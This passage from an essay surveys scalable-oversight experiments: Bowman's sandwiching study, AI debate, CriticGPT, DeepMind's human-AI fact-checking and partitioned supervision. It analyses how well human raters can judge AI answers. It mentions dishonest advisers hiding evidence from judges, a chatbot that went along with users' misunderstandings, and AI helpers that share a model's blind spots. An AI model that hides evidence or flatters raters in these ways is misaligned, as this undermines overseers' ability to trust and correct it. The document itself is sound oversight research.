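| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants worked out their own ways of questioning the chatbot. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question. They also asked whether each possible answer was true or false, starting a new conversation for each one. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than its arithmetic. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

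The experiment was easier than real supervision in several ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. Nobody trained the model on the results. Each test had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one from each because those two beat the model without help.

The participants were also sometimes sure of wrong answers. The researchers combined the four people's votes by multiplying the probabilities they gave each option. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers therefore had 99% confidence. On QuALITY, 88% of the most confident answers were right.

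Multiplying the four people's probabilities assumes that their judgments are independent. If three people are each 80% sure of the same option out of four, multiplying their probabilities and scaling the results to add up to one gives a combined confidence of over 99%. But all four people had consulted the same chatbot, so if it had misled one of them, it had probably misled others.

### Knowing when to defer

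Participants may have needed very little skill in judging the model to achieve the gain on MMLU. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

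A rough calculation supports this. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, the score rises to about 76%, close to the participants' 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the 76.8% that participants scored, so they probably did gain something there by searching the story for what the chatbot had mentioned.

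Deferring in this way works only while people know things the model does not. It would not help lay raters judge a subject they know nothing about, and it will help less as models learn more.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know: surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, which the researchers picked so that an OpenAI model's original answer was right on exactly three. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They scored about 56% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting its original answer every time.

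Conversation gave people some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average change in confidence would have moved someone who began at 50% to 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the person ended up right. In 40 of them, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it.

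The second experiment gave people far more time and information. The 106 participants, freelancers in the UK, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who searched the web without AI averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than everyone in the main experiment.

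Searching the web made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the added confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who verifies a few of them may trust the conclusion.

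These raters are less useful for training than a score of 74% suggests. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, but with a false positive rate of 100%. A reward model could not learn to tell good answers from bad ones using those ratings, because they are all the same. Help is useful to a developer only if it makes people reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

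### Two advisers who argue

Half the participants in the first of these experiments read the model's arguments for both options before they talked to it. This did not significantly raise their accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned the analysis that found this improvement.

Showing a judge arguments for both sides is a simple form of debate, which AI researchers proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models defend different answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. A model is more likely to win if it exposes the other's false claims, so training models to win should teach them not to make false claims. The method depends on it being easier to refute a lie than to tell one.

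*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people in every role. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, had read a science-fiction story from QuALITY. The judge had not read it and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to continue. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both versions with GPT-4 as the adviser or debaters.

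| | Judge right with one adviser | Judge right with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

Debate helped when people did the arguing, although a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate made no significant difference, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

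The danger of relying on a single adviser should therefore grow as models become more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) compared AI advisers of different strengths. Judges agreed with a strong single adviser more often than with a weak one, which made them less accurate because the adviser was often defending the wrong answer. In debates, however, more persuasive advisers led judges to the correct answer more often.

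The mistakes in the human experiment fit this pattern. In 52% of the wrong decisions with a single adviser, the judge had failed to extract crucial evidence that the adviser was hiding, and a cleverer adviser would hide it better. In 46% of the wrong decisions after a debate, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a cleverer debater would be less likely to miss. But the dishonest debater would also improve, and Michael and colleagues concede that there may be dishonest tactics their debaters never discovered. Some mistakes were the judge's own, and in a third of them the judge had stopped after one round or just after switching sides, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning.

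Debate did not cure overconfidence. When judges were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time. The researchers scored each judge by

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who says 50% immediately and stops scores −1. One who is 95% sure scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, before any penalty for length, so a few confident mistakes cancel many successes. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In the other three versions, the average was between −1.16 and −1.24, so those judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time.

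### What debate has to beat

An adviser who is wrong half the time is a useful stand-in for a dishonest model, but it makes debate look better than it might in practice. A real assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right, so a rater who simply agrees with it does fairly well. Recchia and colleagues argue that any method should have to beat this baseline. In 2025 they knew of no published study in which human judges, with any kind of help, had done better than they would have by simply agreeing with a leading model. They also cite a study with weak AI models as judges, in which debate had no consistent overall advantage over an adviser that chose its own answer but did help when that adviser was wrong.

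The judges of the science-fiction debates also differed from lay raters in that they could understand the story but had no access to it, so a single quotation could settle the matter. A lay rater who reads a genuine quotation about how the liver breaks down two drugs may still not know what it implies. Michael and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to gaps in skill, or to political and ethical questions on which judges already hold firm views.

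*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested five kinds of judge on disputed factual claims. All five were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser, but only one kind was human. The most accurate judges, at 78.5%, were AI models given human personas that the debaters knew.

### Critics that invent faults

A critic is simpler than a debate because only one model has to argue, and it always argues against the answer. OpenAI built a critic for computer code called CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

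McAleese and colleagues found that critics that report more of the real faults also report more that do not exist. Invented faults matter most when most answers are right. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 85 are right, and a critic finds fault with 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It raises 12 justified complaints and 17 false ones. An expert can dismiss the false complaints, but a lay rater who believed every complaint would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

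### When a person adds something to an AI fact-checker

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked the more basic question of whether people improve on an AI checker at all. They took 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to users. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers used the most common verdict as its answer, and the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

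The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, more than people recruited online, who could also search the web. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

But the AI did much worse when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for all the others, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Using people's verdicts helped because people and the AI made different mistakes, and because the AI's confidence predicted fairly well where it would fail.

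The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with these hard sentences, each with a separate group of raters. The methods differed in how much of the AI's work they displayed. Help was risky because the AI was less accurate than the people it was helping. The table shows how often raters using two of these methods were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong |
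|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Adding the AI's confidence did not solve the problem. Search results and quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. People still had to draw their own conclusions, and the quotations could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

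One version showed two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. Raters did not rely on it too much, but it did not help them. It contained twice as much text as the next longest version, and they may have ignored it. The AI had not been trained to argue for both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who had the search results and quotations. The majority vote reached 84.5% accuracy on the hard sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. People and the AI together made nearly 30% fewer mistakes than the AI alone.

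These figures may overstate how much the help improved accuracy. Many of the people in that last round had taken part before, and practice alone turned out to make a large difference. In a later round, raters with no help were individually right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the search results and quotations no longer improved the raters' accuracy, and a version with the AI's verdict and confidence lowered it. The researchers had also chosen the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

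The easiest lesson for a developer to apply is not to show raters the AI's verdict. The second is to send people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI, which requires an AI checker whose confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. That set of cases will probably shrink as AI checkers improve. Arena already leaves the fact-checking of its users' battles to AI agents.

### Asking smaller questions

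*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to help people before the model does the work, whereas all the methods above help them judge an existing answer. The paper studies people who ask an AI to build a website but cannot program. These people may leave most of what they want out of their request, and they cannot read the code to check whether they got it.

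The method breaks the request into a tree of smaller topics, such as how to display search results. For each topic, the AI asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The AI then summarises the answers and uses them to revise the remaining topics. At the end, it writes a requirements document describing what the website should do.

To test the method, the researchers had AI models write detailed requirements based on real websites. Another AI model then played a user who had those requirements in mind but began with a vague request. The score is the share of the hidden requirements that an AI judge found in the final document.

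| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement, which is the gain for Gemini over ordinary conversation, a method that worked unusually badly with Gemini. The gain over the models' coding tools is 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. The simulated users could also consult a complete list of requirements, whereas real people often discover what they want only when they see it.

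The small questions suit lay people because they mostly concern the user's own wishes, on which, in Coyne's terms, the user has the last word. A café owner can say whether customers should be able to book a table, but could not usefully choose between two ways of storing passwords. Breaking a question into parts does not help if one part still needs an expert.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

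A question may also be too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease.

In their procedure, each question has K possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the right one. A yes settles the question. A no rules out one wrong answer, and a large collection of these can still reveal how accurate a model is. A correct answer is never the one ruled out. An incorrect answer is the one ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1), because the choice of specialist was random. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer, then

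accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model that guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 25%.

Each "no" contains less information than a full answer, so developers need more of them. Estimating this model's 70% accuracy equally precisely takes 1 + (K − 2)/0.7 times as many, or nearly four times. That may still be worthwhile if nobody can supply full answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between automatically designed AI systems, and report that this improved the systems' performance.

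The formula assumes that specialists never rule out the right answer, and even a few mistakes can distort its estimate. If 5% of the ruled-out answers are correct, the 70% model avoids the ruled-out answer only 87% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 61%. The method also needs answers that divide neatly between fields. Multiple-choice diagnoses may do so, but a page of advice about an injury at work does not.

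### Helpers with the same faults as the model

Most of these methods use AI to judge AI, and the helper may have the same faults as the model it helps to judge. If both learned a myth from the same websites, the helper will not point it out. Suppose a lay rater spots 40% of errors alone, as in the first section's example, and a helper points out 60% of the errors the rater misses. Together they catch 76%. But if the helper shares the model's faults and points out only 20% of the errors the rater misses, they catch 52%. A developer who tests the helper on errors planted by people might measure 76% and not discover that the rate is 52% for the model's own errors.

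The helper may also have learned faults from lay raters' feedback. The chatbot in Bowman's experiment had been trained with RLHF, and participants noticed that it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings. Such a helper may well confirm a rater's mistaken judgement when asked to.

Shared faults do not explain every failure. In Recchia's second experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the questions for checking them, and participants did not benefit from the questions. Experts who reviewed the wrong answers thought that at least one of the questions for each would probably have led a non-expert towards the truth, even though one would expect GPT-4 to miss its own mistakes. But they considered only about 40% of all the questions useful, so participants may have spent their time on the others.

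One reply to the objection is to have the AI supply evidence that a person can verify without trusting it. The quotations in the debates and in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment were genuine, however the AI interpreted them. The AI still chose which quotations to show, and it could leave out an important one. Debate is meant to address this by rewarding an opponent for producing the missing quotation. But if both debaters are copies of one model, neither can supply a fact that the model lacks.

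The other reply is that people make different mistakes from the AI, so a person can catch some errors that both the model and its helper miss. DeepMind's raters did this on sentences where its AI fact-checker had low confidence, but they could not correct its high-confidence errors because the procedure never sent them those sentences.

Developers can measure how much a helper shares the model's faults by having experts check a sample of the final judgements, as sandwiching requires. The sample would need to include cases that the AI considered easy. Jain and colleagues expect such checks to become harder as AI improves, because researchers will struggle to find experts whose answers are better than the AI's, and on moral questions there may already be no agreed answers to check against.
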